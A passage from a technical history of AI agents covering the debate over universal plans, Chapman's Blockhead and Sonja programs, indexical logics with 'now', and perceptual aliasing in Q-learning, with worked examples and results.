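Ginsberg compares this with the number of circuits that g gates can form. A gate with two inputs can receive four input combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 types of gate. Each of the 2g gate inputs and each of the a outputs connects to one of the g gates or n sensors. This gives at most 16ᵍ(g + n)²ᵍ⁺ᵃ circuits.

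Each circuit computes only one function, so expressing every plan takes at least as many circuits as there are plans. Ginsberg concludes that the number of gates must grow on the order of 2ⁿ for n sensors. For a circuit that only decides whether to take a single action, his formulas give about 31,000 gates with 20 sensors and about 20 million with 30. He adds that settling for nearly correct actions wouldn't help, since deciding whether to act at all already needs this many gates.

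Ginsberg's example is a set of nine lettered blocks that the agent must stack to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks can form 9! = 362,880 different single stacks, plus further arrangements in several piles. Nils Nilsson had found a universal plan for this task, but Ginsberg says he did so only by inventing sensors for it. One reported how much of the word was already in place, and another reported which block to move first to clear the top of a given block. Ginsberg was hardly surprised that a small circuit could do the rest.

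Ginsberg also doubted that everyday tasks are regular enough for small circuits to handle. He imagined a person trying to stack two blocks while a baby keeps moving the first one. After a while the person would try something new, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice may depend on whose baby it is. He accepted approximate universal plans for video games and walking, but concluded that in general an agent has to do some inference while it acts.

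### Blockhead

Chapman replied in the same issue of *AI Magazine* with two general points and a program. First, he objected that Ginsberg's count applies to arbitrary functions, but real tasks have regularities that a designer can exploit. By the same reasoning, vision would be impossible, because an arbitrary function of the pixels in an image also needs an exponentially large circuit. Second, he argued that a universal plan has no memory, whereas Pengi's markers carry information from one tick to the next, so Pengi can respond differently to identical images. He cited John Tsotsos's result that a small amount of memory can reduce the circuitry for vision from exponential to linear in the number of pixels.

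The program, Blockhead, has a central circuit of 152 gates and a visual system with a few of Pengi's operators. Chapman generalized the task so that Blockhead copies whichever stack is furthest to the right. A person who wants it to spell "fruitcake" builds a model of the word there, and can change the goal by changing the model, without altering the circuit. Chapman ran Blockhead on a problem with 45 blocks and reports that it acts correctly in all 45! (about 10⁵⁶) configurations.

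Blockhead has five markers. Its operators can find a point with given properties, walk a marker a set distance, jump it across empty space to the next object, or place it where another marker is. Its only physical action is to put the block under one marker on the place under another. It builds the copy from the bottom up:

1. The find operator puts marker 1 on any block. Blockhead walks the marker down until it reaches the table, then up one block, so that it rests on the bottom block of a stack. It jumps the marker to the right until there is nothing further to the right. Marker 1 is now on the bottom block of the model, which in Chapman's example has the letter e.
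2. Blockhead passes this letter to the find operator, which puts marker 2 on a block with an e.
3. Marker 3 starts on the same block and walks up until it is in mid-air, then back down onto the top block of the pile. If markers 2 and 3 coincide, the e has nothing on top of it. Otherwise Blockhead moves the top block to the table, where marker 4 holds a place, and checks again.
4. Blockhead puts the e on the table to start the copy and moves marker 5 to it. Later blocks go on top of the copy, and marker 5 moves up with them.
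5. Marker 1 walks up one block in the model. If it is over another block, Blockhead repeats the process from step 2 with the new letter. If it is over empty space, the copy is complete.

Chapman says that nearly every other AI approach would start with a database of statements such as (ON B0648 B1673). Blockhead doesn't store any. It treats all the blocks on top of the e as junk, whatever their letters, and can use any spare e. A goal that used a fixed name for each block would have to specify which e to use, although the person who built the model doesn't care which one is used.

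Blockhead's markers supply the same facts as Nilsson's special sensors. Markers 1 and 5 show how far the copy has got, and marker 3 finds the block to move first. But Blockhead works these facts out using operators that could serve many other tasks. Only the ability to read letters is special, and Chapman says that colours, which human vision handles directly, could replace the letters. This is a good answer to the charge that the sensors had done the work in advance. However, Blockhead has to move its markers many times between one block and the next, which is a form of the computation during action that Ginsberg had asked for.

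Chapman's description of one step is incomplete. When the find operator looks for an e, it could land on the e in the model. Blockhead can test whether two markers coincide, so it could reject that block, but repeated letters are harder to handle. Suppose the model spells "banana" and Blockhead has placed the last two letters, an n on top of an a. The next letter is another a. If the operator finds the a at the bottom of the copy, Blockhead will remove the n it has just placed, treating it as junk. A block's letter doesn't show whether the block is part of the model, part of the copy or spare, so the circuit has to check this in some other way.

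Blockhead shows that a huge number of configurations doesn't necessarily require a huge circuit. It doesn't show that most interesting tasks have a similar shortcut, and Ginsberg had allowed that some do. Chapman called both the problem and the program trivial and said he had written Blockhead in a day. In a further reply, *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) distinguished systems that specify an action for every situation from those that cover only some situations, mainly to store the results of earlier planning. He thought Chapman's article accepted this distinction. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) presents the dispute as a trade-off between time and memory, and defends using more memory to get faster responses.

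Later work on computational complexity made the limits more precise. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Backstrom describe Selman's result that universal plans whose size grows only polynomially with the problem almost certainly can't always produce the shortest solution, even in a world of blocks. This doesn't affect Blockhead, which doesn't try to find the shortest solution. It takes whichever e block the operator finds, even if that block is under ten others and another e is free.

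Jonsson and Backstrom's own theorem is harder to avoid. It concerns universal plans that are small and fast, and requires only that they eventually reach the goal whenever it is reachable. They prove that certain planning problems have no such plan unless the polynomial hierarchy, a nested series of complexity classes, collapses, and most theorists believe it doesn't.

The proof turns the satisfiability problem, in which one must set each of n variables to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied, into a planning problem. Each action either sets one variable or marks a clause that the choices so far satisfy. No action can be undone or repeated, so any run ends within 8n³ + 2n steps. A small, fast universal plan would therefore solve every satisfiability problem quickly, which most theorists think is impossible.

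The same reasoning applies to a controller with markers if it is small and chooses each action quickly, because a polynomial number of quick steps is still quick. If speed doesn't matter, a small program can work out a whole plan at each step and output only its first action, and if size doesn't matter, an enormous table can give the answer immediately. Ginsberg was right that no compact circuit can handle every problem, but a planner that has to answer in time faces the same limit. Chapman's case rests on tasks like copying a stack, where a few glances are enough to determine what to do next.

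Chapman thought planners were for solving a puzzle once and for all, while Pengi was for dealing with recurring opportunities. He also rejected proposals to combine a planner with a reactive system because he thought the result would have the worst features of both. Researchers later used planners to automatically derive controllers that use markers. Blockhead accepts any stack as its goal but can't accept other kinds of goals, such as "put the k in the box".

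### Instructions during a game

Words can express a wider range of goals than a model stack, but the system must then connect the words with what it sees. In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) criticised the usual assumption that a robot carries out a plan the way a computer runs a program, partly because the robot must first match the plan's names to objects. They suggested treating a plan more like advice to someone who already knows how to do most of the job.

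To study such advice, Agre and Chapman videotaped pairs of people playing arcade games together. When one player called "Turn left!", the other usually didn't turn at once, often because the doorway on the left was still some way ahead. If a monster was hiding behind a door on the right, the player killed it before turning left. One player went past the turning to collect an energy pod and then came back. Agre and Chapman say a viewer would generally agree that these players had followed the instruction. The words were enough because both players could see the same screen and knew what a sensible player would do there.

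Chapman's *Vision, Instruction, and Action* (1990) describes Sonja, a program that takes this kind of advice while playing the video game Amazon. The player controls a woman warrior in a dungeon with ghosts, demons and useful objects. Sonja can play without help at the level of a competent beginner. It can fight monsters, pick up and use tools, and find its way through the maze, but it doesn't always choose well when several actions are reasonable. A human adviser can then suggest what to do.

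Like Pengi, Sonja has a marker-based visual system and a digital circuit that selects actions. An instruction redirects Sonja's visual attention and influences which of its existing activities it pursues. In Chapman's example, one amulet is beside the warrior and two more are in a nearby room when the adviser says, "Go in and get the amulet."

Sonja has no stored link between the phrase "the amulet" and any of the three objects, so it searches the scene. The words "go in" rule out the amulet beside the warrior, because going into the room and coming back out to get it wouldn't count as following the instruction. To exclude that amulet, Sonja has to detect that certain walls form a room and determine which amulets are inside. Sonja then picks the lower of the two remaining amulets as the more likely referent and heads for the doorway without asking for clarification.

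A ghost blocks the way. Sonja kills it with throwing stars and starts shooting at a demon that is also in the way. The adviser says, "Use a knife." In Amazon, a knife can force a lock or kill a monster. There is no door to open here, so Sonja throws the knife at the demon. Killing the demon with stars would take three of them and a couple of seconds, during which it could breathe fireballs at the warrior. Sonja then continues towards the lower amulet, having followed one instruction while following another.

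The adviser meant the upper amulet, but the misunderstanding only becomes visible when the warrior enters the room and turns downwards. The adviser says, "No, the other one!" Sonja finds another object that fits "the amulet", changes direction and picks up the upper one. The correction depends on the earlier instruction, on Sonja's choice so far and on there being only one other candidate in the room, because it doesn't describe either amulet. If there had been three amulets, "the other one" would have left two possibilities.

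The adviser could also catch mistakes early, because the warrior's movement showed how Sonja had interpreted the instruction before the warrior picked anything up. A mistake about "Use a knife" would have been harder to correct, since each knife works only once and the adviser would have noticed the mistake only after the knife was thrown. A robot can therefore act on the most likely interpretation more safely when its first movements are slow and reversible than when they can break something.

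Sonja keeps its chosen amulet through two fights and doesn't switch just because another is closer, so its reading of the instruction is object-fixed. The adviser can still change the referent without knowing anything about markers or gates. Chapman argues that this works only if Sonja's vision resembles a person's. If its visual system didn't pick out the same rooms as the adviser's, "go in" would not narrow the choice as the adviser expects.

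Sonja rejects instructions that make no sense in the current situation. It barely analyzes grammar, and the earliest stages of its vision are simulated. An instruction can only call on activities that Chapman built into the program, such as going somewhere, fighting or using a tool. Sonja could follow an instruction to spare a particular monster only if he had built in that activity. Chapman says that Sonja would have managed this scene without help, and that he was micromanaging it to show how instructions work. The example shows a way to resolve and correct a reference, but not that instructions improve Sonja's play.

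### A slot for the current tool

In 1989 Pattie Maes introduced behaviour networks, in which a designer can state a goal directly as a condition, such as ball-in-box. Rhodes (1995) explains in *Pronomes in Behavior Nets* that each behaviour in such a network has separate lists of preconditions, conditions it should make true and conditions it should make false. For example, putting a ball in a box requires box-open and ball-in-grasper, and should make ball-in-box true and ball-in-grasper false.

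The network chooses among behaviours by passing a quantity called activation between them. The goal ball-in-box sends activation to the behaviour that puts the ball in the box. If the robot isn't holding the ball, that behaviour passes activation to one that would pick it up. Conditions that are already true also send activation to the behaviours that require them. A behaviour runs when all its preconditions are met and it has enough activation. The network keeps recalculating activation, so it can respond to unexpected events. It can also handle several competing goals.

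Behaviours don't have variables, so the links between them can be set up before the robot starts. Maes recommended Agre's indexical-functional aspects as a substitute for variables. Instead of a behaviour for going to coordinates (x, y), a robot could have one for going to the nearest doorway. The doorway matters because it leads to the next room, and the robot's surroundings determine which doorway is nearest. The number of things the network has to distinguish then depends on the number of functions relevant to the robot, not the number of objects.

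Rhodes found that this fails when several objects can fill the same role but aren't interchangeable. A robot with 50 tools can't rely on "get the nearest tool", because it needs a hammer for a nail and a screwdriver for a screw. It would need a separate behaviour for getting each tool, even though its hand moves in much the same way each time. It would also need separate behaviours for finding each tool and for coming within reach of it, for a total of 150.

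He solved this by adding a pronome, a term from Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*. A pronome is a slot that holds whatever the agent is currently attending to in a certain role. One behaviour puts the hammer in the "tool" slot, and another puts the screwdriver there. The behaviours "find the attended tool", "come within reach of the attended tool" and "get the attended tool" then work for any tool. The robot in the example needs 50 behaviours to fill the slot and three to act on what is in it, or 53 in total, plus one more for each new tool it learns about.

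The contents of one slot can also determine those of another. For example, one behaviour can put the attended tool's location into a "location" slot, where a general behaviour for going to the attended location can use it. Rhodes compares this to how early programmers passed a value to a subroutine by leaving it at an agreed place in memory.

That comparison makes the slot look much like a variable. Unlike a Pengi marker, which is on an object in the image, the tool slot can stand for a hammer before the robot has found one, because "find the attended tool" comes after the slot is filled. Something other than current perception therefore has to specify what the robot is looking for. In Rhodes's design, the behaviours that fill the slots do this, with one behaviour for each object the agent has to distinguish. The shared behaviours refer to things by role, but the network still contains a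 way to pick out each tool.

Pronomes also require the network to do some things in a fixed order. An ordinary behaviour network can work towards all of a behaviour's preconditions at once, so a robot trying to pound a nail could get the attended tool before it has put the hammer in the slot. Rhodes therefore let designers list preconditions in order. The behaviour for pounding a nail first sends activation to "attend to the hammer" and then to "get the attended tool". If the hammer is no longer in the slot, the network goes back to attending to it.

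Some behaviours suit only one object. Rhodes gives the example of buying a hammer at a shop called Hammers-R-Us. This leaves the robot holding the tool it is attending to only if that tool is a hammer. He added a condition that makes the network ignore this behaviour whenever something else is in the slot.

Rhodes also imagined a librarian robot with several requests at once. Each request would create behaviours for attending to the particular book and person, along with the goal that the robot attend to both and that the attended person then have the attended book. The order matters here too. If the goal were only "the attended person has the attended book", the robot could satisfy it by attending to an earlier reader who already had a book, much as the robot in the tray example could satisfy its goal by turning its camera. Specifying whom and what to attend to prevents this, but by identifying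 the person and the book.

Rhodes implemented and tested the extended networks but gives no success rates. The networks worked as he expected under normal conditions but performed poorly when an action failed. They kept no record of earlier attempts, so they sometimes repeated a failed action forever. When Rhodes adjusted them to give up more easily, they often alternated between two solutions without completing either.

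The slot caused another problem. Even if the robot had no way to get a hammer, the behaviour for pounding a nail could keep the hammer in the tool slot and stop every other behaviour from using that slot. Rhodes was testing a solution to both problems when he wrote the paper. The robot could also walk past a hammer it would soon need without picking it up, because the slot didn't yet contain a hammer.

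### A logic with "now" in it

Lespérance and Levesque took a different approach in their 1995 account of indexical knowledge and robot action. They kept the explicit sentences of classical AI and added indexical terms to the language. Ismail illustrates the treatment of time with a plan in their style:

if(At(now, WalkLightOn), Cross, noOp)

The plan is for the robot to cross the street if the walk light is on when it acts, and otherwise to do nothing. The word "now" in the plan refers to the moment the robot uses it, not the moment someone wrote it, so the same plan works every day.

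To cross, the robot has to know that the light is on at that moment, but it doesn't have to know what time it is. If it knew only that the light would be on at 12:00, it would still have to know when 12:00 had come, just as Perry's professor had to realise that it was noon. A plan that specified 12:00 instead of "now" would fail in another way, because a robot carrying it out at 12:05 would decide whether to cross based on the light's state at 12:00, which might have changed since.

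Ismail distinguishes two uses of "now" that correspond to the two readings of a role-based goal. When someone says "It is now raining", the word refers to the time of speaking, but when a note on a door says "I am not in now", it refers to the time at which somebody reads the note. A robot might be given the goal that the block it is looking at now should be in the tray. This goal is object-fixed if "now" refers to the time when the robot received it, and role-following if the robot interprets "now" afresh at each check. Adding "now" to the language therefore doesn't settle which reading the person intended.

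The robot's beliefs about the present are harder to manage than its plans. A sentence in its memory such as "it is raining now" may become false a minute later, and editing every such sentence at each time step would take a lot of computation. Lespérance and Levesque suggested replacing "now" in all of them with a new constant, say t₁, and adding the sentence t₁ = now. As time passes, the robot has to update only that sentence.

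Ismail objects that ordinary reasoning about equality would undo this. The robot could again infer "it is raining now" from "it is raining at t₁" and t₁ = now, and store a sentence that soon becomes false. The designer would have to block such inferences. Ismail also finds it unnatural for an agent to erase a belief at every tick and keep no memory of having held it.

Ismail's own system keeps "now" out of the reasoning language. Its sentences mention particular times, such as t₁ and t₂, and a variable called NOW in the perception and movement layer holds the current time, so the passage of time doesn't make any stored sentence false. The system differs less from Lespérance and Levesque's proposal than it seems to, because the sentence t₁ = now contains the same information as a variable whose value is t₁. Moving that information out of the reasoning language lets Ismail use ordinary first-order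 logic for reasoning, without the special rules for equality.

The rules for acting make his system indexical. A designer can give the agent a directive of the form Whenever(*s*, *a*), which tells it to do *a* whenever it believes that *s* holds. The system schedules *a* if it finds a belief that *s* holds at the time currently in NOW.

Ismail applies this to Perry's shopper, who has the directive Whenever(Messy(I), FixIt). At 12:00 the agent doesn't believe it is making a mess. At 12:01 it believes the author of Perry's article is making one, but the directive still doesn't apply. At 12:02 it learns that it is that author. Assuming the mess has continued, it infers that Messy(I) holds at the time currently stored in the variable, and it fixes the mess. The clock readings don't affect what it does.

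A designer can add such a directive without rewiring anything. However, the rules require that, before each action, the agent has drawn every conclusion that follows from its beliefs. In first-order logic there are always infinitely many such conclusions, so a practical system would have to stop reasoning at some point.

The rules also treat a missing belief as if the condition were false. This is safe for the walk light, because a robot that hasn't looked stays where it is. But if the designer instead writes the plan as "if a car is coming, wait; otherwise cross", a robot that hasn't looked for cars has no belief that one is coming, so it crosses. The logic specifies which fact matters, but the designer still has to make sure that the robot looks.

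Ismail holds that "here" and "this" can be reduced to "I" and "now". "Here" becomes the place where I am now, and "this" becomes the object that you are pointing at now. These definitions specify what the words refer to, but they don't provide a way to follow the speaker's finger to a block or to keep track of the block after the speaker lowers the hand. This is close to Agre's objection that a logic with "I" in it would leave out how an agent keeps track of its cup.

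Ismail comes closer to meeting the objection than a logic alone could, because his system pairs symbols for visible objects with perceptual records. But none of the rules he prints changes those pairings. He leaves that to perception, which his rules don't cover. If someone moves the cup while the agent is reasoning, a separate process has to find it and reconnect it to the right symbol.

Agre's objection is weaker if Lespérance and Levesque's account is read as a description of what a robot needs to know. A designer can use the statement that the light must be on now, even if it doesn't explain how the robot detects the light. Sonja comes closest to combining a goal that a person can state with a way to find what the words refer to, but only within the activities that Chapman had already built into it.

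## Perceptual aliasing in reinforcement learning, 1990–2003

Pengi, Blockhead and Sonja follow rules that their designers built in. Reinforcement learning offered a way to avoid writing such rules by hand, but a program with markers then has to learn where to look as well as what to do. Steven Whitehead and Dana Ballard, at the University of Rochester, built such a program and found that a standard learning method didn't work for it. In *Active Perception and Reinforcement Learning* (1990), they blamed what they called perceptual aliasing. As the program moved its markers, different situations in the world produced the same internal state.

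### One-step Q-learning

The method was Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins had introduced in 1989. For each state s and action a, the learner stores a number, Q(s, a), that estimates the total discounted reward it will receive if it takes action a in state s and then always chooses the best action it knows. The learner usually takes the action with the highest number. Occasionally it picks an action at random, because it can correct an estimate only by trying the action.

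Suppose the learner takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then changes one entry in the table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The target, r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards the target. If the old entry is 40, the reward is 0, the best entry in the new state is 80, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, then the target is 72 and the entry rises to 43.2.

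The learner updates its table using the entry for the next state, without waiting for the episode to end, so information about a distant reward spreads backwards through the table one state at a time. Watkins proved that this leads to an optimal policy if the learner keeps trying every action and gradually lowers α. The proof assumes the Markov property, so the value of the next state must not depend on how the learner reached it.

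### Two markers and a green block

In *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, Whitehead and Ballard (1991) gave their agent a task with simulated blocks. A conveyor belt delivers a pile of four red, green and blue blocks, exactly one of which is green. The agent earns 5,000 points for picking up the green block and nothing otherwise. It can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it, so it may first have to remove up to three others. A new pile arrives after a success or after 30 steps without one.

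The agent has two markers. Eight actions belong to the action marker:

- One grasps the object under the marker.
- One places the held block on top of the object under the marker.
- Six move the marker: to a red, green or blue block, to the top or bottom of the current stack, or to the table.

The attention marker has the same six movements but can't grasp or place anything. Whitehead and Ballard call its movements perceptual actions because they change only what the agent sees. They call the other eight actions overt. These include the action marker's movements, which determine the block the hand will act on.

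The agent's internal state consists of 20 bits. For each of the two markers, seven bits encode the colour of the marked object, whether it is a block or the table, how many blocks are above it (from 0 to 3), whether it rests on the table and whether the hand is holding it. Two more bits encode whether the markers line up vertically or horizontally. The last four encode whether the scene contains anything red, anything green and anything blue, and whether the hand is holding something.

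Twenty bits allow about a million patterns, however many blocks there are. If every block has a name, the number of possible states grows as blocks are added, as in Ginsberg's "fruitcake" example.

The goal is easy to state by role, as "the block I'm holding is green". When the action marker is on the held block, the agent can check the goal using only two items in its internal state, the block's colour and whether the hand is holding it. Judging how far the agent is from the goal is harder, because that depends on blocks that may not be under either marker.

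Suppose the action marker is on the red block at the top of a stack, and the green block is somewhere below it. If the attention marker is on the green block, the internal state shows how many blocks the agent has to remove. If the attention marker is on a blue block at the side, the 20-bit internal state is the same whether one or two blocks cover the green one. The two piles then share a row in the Q table, even though they are at different distances from the reward. Aliasing also works in the other direction, because one pile produces several internal states as the markers move, and what the agent learns about one doesn't carry over to the others.

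The agent should therefore keep its attention marker on the green block. But it has no reason to prefer green until it has solved the task a few times, and it can't learn to solve the task reliably while its internal states are misleading.

### A corridor with two identical cells

A made-up example shows what aliasing does to the table. A corridor has five cells, numbered from the goal, so cell 1 is next to it. Entering the goal earns 100 and ends the episode, every other step earns 0, and γ is 0.9. The agent can step forward, towards the goal, or back. Cells 1 and 5 look alike, so they share entries in the table, and the agent visits them equally often. The update rule doesn't discount the reward from the very next step, so stepping into the goal from cell 1 is worth the full 100. (The earlier tray example applied one more factor of 0.9, which makes no difference to which action scores higher.)

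Let V be the shared value of stepping forward from cell 1 or cell 5. In cell 1 the target is 100. In cell 5, stepping forward leads to cell 4, and the best action there turns out to be stepping back into the cell that looks like cell 1. That action is worth 0.9V, so the target in cell 5 is 0.9 × 0.9V = 0.81V. The shared entry settles at the average of the two targets:

V = ½(100 + 0.81V), which gives V = 100/1.19 ≈ 84.0

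The other entries follow from this one:

| Position | Learned value of stepping forward | Learned value of stepping back | Correct value of stepping forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 | 75.6 | 61.3 | 90 |
| Cell 3 | 68.1 | 68.1 | 81 |
| Cell 4 | 61.3 | 75.6 | 72.9 |
| Cells 1 and 5 | 84.0 | 71.8 | 100 in cell 1, 65.6 in cell 5 |

(The value for stepping back from cells 1 and 5 assumes that an agent in cell 5 bumps into a wall and stays there.)

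From cell 4, the agent steps back to cell 5 because cell 5 looks like the cell next to the goal. From cell 5 it steps forward to cell 4, then back again. In cell 3 the two directions tie, so the agent may or may not enter this loop. But the policy "always forward" would reach the goal from every cell.

The agent can't shuttle forever, because the loop violates the assumption of equal visits. While the agent moves between cells 4 and 5, it keeps updating the shared value towards the low target from cell 5 and never towards 100. Once V drops below about 68, stepping back from cell 4 is worth less than the 61.3 stored for stepping forward. The agent then goes forward and reaches the goal, V rises again, and the loop eventually returns.

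Whitehead and Ballard used a similar corridor with a reward of 5,000 and a discount of 0.8. The two cells that looked alike had correct values of 2,048 and 4,000. Even when the learner started with the best policy, it moved away from that policy and then kept switching between policies.

The error comes from using the shared entry to estimate future returns. Suppose the agent instead follows the policy "always forward" and records the full return from each episode. From cell 4, stepping forward reaches the goal in four steps, for a return of 100 × 0.9³ = 72.9. Stepping back first and then going forward takes six steps, for a return of 100 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 59.0, so stepping forward is better. The shared entry is still an average, now of 100 and 65.6, but it no longer affects the neighbouring cells.

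In his 1992 thesis, Whitehead named two kinds of damage from perceptual aliasing, and Crook and Hayes (2003) use the same terms in *Learning in a State of Confusion*. Local impairment occurs when situations that look alike need different actions, so the agent must get at least one of them wrong. Global impairment occurs when a misleading value spreads to situations that the agent can recognise correctly. The corridor shows only global impairment, since forward is the right action in both of the identical-looking cells.

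### Looking around before acting

Whitehead and Ballard's remedy relies on the agent's ability to change its view. If one marker position gives a misleading picture of the pile, another may give a clear one. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Before touching anything, the agent moves its attention marker four times and collects the internal states it sees. With the one it started from, there are at most five.
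2. It looks up every overt action in each of these internal states. Nine times out of ten it chooses the action with the highest value anywhere in the collection, and otherwise it acts at random.
3. It finds the internal state in which the chosen action has its highest value. Whitehead and Ballard call this pair of state and action the lion, because it takes the lion's share of the credit or blame for what happens.
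4. The agent carries out the action, looks around again and works out a target from the reward and the highest value among its new views.
5. If the lion's value was higher than the target, the agent suspects that the lion's internal state is aliased and resets the value to zero. Otherwise it makes the usual Q-learning update.
6. It adjusts the values of the same action in the other internal states from step 1 by a smaller amount, in proportion to the lion's error.

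The agent learns where to look by a similar rule, which shifts the value of each marker movement towards the value of the internal state it leads to. Since the values of aliased states keep falling back to zero, the agent comes to prefer movements that produce unambiguous views.

The corridor example shows why an overestimate reveals an aliased state. Suppose the agent can look up, and the ceiling has one picture above cell 1 and a different one above cell 5. In cell 5, the view straight ahead has a value of 84.0, but stepping forward gives a target of only 0.9 × 75.6 ≈ 68.1, so the agent resets that value to zero. The value of the picture view starts at zero and climbs to the correct 65.6 without overshooting, because the same step from cell 5 always has the same result. This holds only if the agent also uses an unambiguous view in every state between cell 5 and the goal.

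Whitehead and Ballard had first tried a milder method from John Grefenstette's work, which lowers a state's value according to how much its returns vary. It did poorly on the blocks task. Once the agent favours one policy, it meets some of the situations that an aliased state represents much more often than others, so the returns from a very misleading state can vary little.

The lion procedure did much better. Whitehead and Ballard ran it 200 times on 1,000 random piles. The average number of overt actions per pile fell from near the limit of 30 to just under 12, about 25% more than the minimum. The agent began to improve at once on piles where the green block was clear, after 10 to 20 piles where one block had to be removed, after 50 to 60 where two did, and after 70 to 80 where three did. By the end it still failed on about a tenth of the hardest piles, though raising the limit to 40 steps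 almost always gave it enough time.

Their graph compares the procedure with random actions and with the shortest solutions, but not with plain Q-learning. Crook and Hayes report that plain one-step Q-learning did only slightly better than random on this task. The procedure clearly did better than plain Q-learning, but it's unclear by how much.

The internal states also fell short of what the theory required. After 1,000 piles, the lion's value was still too high about 5% of the time in the easiest states and about 45% of the time in the hardest. Whitehead and Ballard attribute part of this to chain reactions, in which one reset makes the values of earlier states look too high as well. In another test, they added up to 20 extra blocks, so that stacks could grow too tall for the two-bit height sensor. Some piles then had no unambiguous view, but the agent was only slightly slower and less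 successful, so the procedure can tolerate some aliasing.

The algorithm handles chance events poorly. If a stack topples once, the agent may receive less than it estimated for a good state and reset that state's value to zero. Whitehead and Ballard warn that a single accident can destroy an otherwise perfect policy. They suggest ignoring small or occasional overestimates, or resetting a value to 95% of the lower estimate instead of zero, but they had not tested either idea.

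Crook (2006), in a doctoral thesis also called *Learning in a State of Confusion*, lists further conditions. Sensing must be free of noise, the number of states and actions must be finite, and rewards can't be negative. The last condition is easy to relax by resetting values to the lowest one seen so far. Crook also finds the strict division between looking and acting artificial, because a step to the left may reveal something new, and turning to look at something may alert an observer.

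The most demanding condition is that every situation must have at least one unambiguous view. This excludes any task in which the right action depends on something the agent can no longer see or hear. Whitehead and Ballard give the example of a bus driver who hears the bell and has to remember it until the next stop.

### Remembering what came before

An agent with some memory could pass the bus driver's test. It could also tell cells 1 and 5 apart, although they look identical, because it enters cell 1 from cell 2 and cell 5 from cell 4.

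The simplest design adds a fixed number of past observations to the current one. Whitehead and Long-Ji Lin reviewed several memory methods in 1995, including a neural network that takes in the current observation and the last N observations and actions. The designer must choose N, and in *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning*, Andrew McCallum points out that too small a value leaves the aliasing in place, while a larger value than necessary increases the number of internal states exponentially. Two successive 20-bit observations, for example, can form up to 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion. Most tasks also need more memory at some steps than at others.

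Whitehead and Lin also considered recurrent networks, which feed some of their activity back into the next step. These networks can in principle retain a fact from any point in the past, but Crook notes that in practice new experiences can swamp the old ones.

Lonnie Chrisman took a different approach in 1992. His agent builds a probabilistic model of the world with hidden states and tracks the probability of being in each one. If the model can't predict the next observation, the agent adds more hidden states. In the corridor, it would discover that stepping forward from the same view sometimes leads to the goal and sometimes to cell 4, and it would use two hidden states to represent that view.

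The method requires heavy computation and a stored record of observations and actions. Crook adds that the agent tries to predict everything it perceives, whether or not it matters to the task. In the block task, such an agent might add hidden states to predict the colours of blocks it never needs to move.

McCallum's utile distinction memory, from 1993, splits a state only if doing so helps to predict reward. The agent compares the returns that follow different routes into the same state, and if the difference is statistically significant, it gives those routes separate states. This produces a smaller model, but learning is very slow because the agent needs many steps to gather enough evidence for each comparison. The test also covers only one previous step, so the agent struggles to discover when a longer memory would be useful. Crook describes later work by Hartley, who found that learning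 the model and the policy together was unstable. When performance declined, it tended to collapse completely, because the model and the policy each depended on the other being roughly right.

McCallum then dropped the model and stored the agent's raw experience. In nearest sequence memory, the agent searches its history for the moments preceded by the longest match to its recent actions, observations and rewards, and uses the values stored with those moments. It learned much faster than Chrisman's method or McCallum's earlier one. But the method has no test for which differences between histories matter, so it treats random noise as a real difference. An agent that reaches the end of the same hallway from two different offices may also have to learn twice what to do there, because the number of steps differed.

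Two later methods by McCallum, utile suffix memory and U-Tree, store experience in the same way but also test whether a distinction predicts reward. They arrange observations and actions in a tree and add a branch when the returns on either side of it differ. U-Tree can branch on a single feature of a current or earlier observation, such as a colour, so it can ignore irrelevant features as well as recall relevant ones. The number of possible branches grows quickly with the number of features. In utile suffix memory, the designer also has to set in advance how far back to search for new branches, and the method has difficulty discovering that older observations or actions are useful.

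A memory-based agent also has no previous observations to consult at the start, so it cannot tell cell 1 of the corridor from cell 5 if its first view fits both. Whitehead and Lin therefore restricted where their memory-based agents could begin. An agent that can look around avoids this problem, provided that there is something informative to see.

### Longer updates without memory

Michael Littman asked in 1994 how much an agent loses if it has neither memory nor a better view of its surroundings. A memoryless policy chooses each action from the current observation alone. Littman called such a policy satisficing if it reaches the goal from every starting point, however slowly.

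One of his test cases was a nine-by-six grid with obstacles, in which the agent sees only the eight squares around it. Crook and Hayes describe three separate places in this grid where the agent sees the same thing. Directly below the goal it should go north, just to the left of the goal it should go south to get around an obstacle, and in the third place either direction works. A memoryless policy has to choose one direction for all three, and the best one chooses north. The resulting error to the left of the goal is an example of local impairment, which no change in the learning rule can fix.

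Summed over all starting squares, the shortest routes in this world take 404 steps, and Littman found by systematic search that the best memoryless policy takes 416, about 3% more. Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan showed in the same year that in other worlds a memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, and in some tasks no satisficing memoryless policy exists.

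Where a good memoryless policy exists, the learner still has to find it despite global impairment. It can do this by relying less on the entry for the next state. Whitehead and Ballard describe a version of Q-learning that waits n steps before each update and uses the target

rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

where V(sₜ₊ₙ) is the highest Q value in the state reached after n steps. In the illustrative corridor, an agent going forward from cell 4 reaches the goal on the fourth step. With n = 3 the target still uses the misleading shared entry, and with n = 4 it uses only rewards the agent has received.

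An eligibility trace blends targets of different lengths, so the designer doesn't have to choose a single n. The learner keeps a fading record of its recent observations and actions. When the latest estimate is wrong, the learner also corrects earlier entries, scaling the correction by (γλ)ᵏ for an entry from k steps ago. With λ = 0, only the latest entry changes. With γ = λ = 0.9, an entry from four steps ago receives about 43% of the correction.

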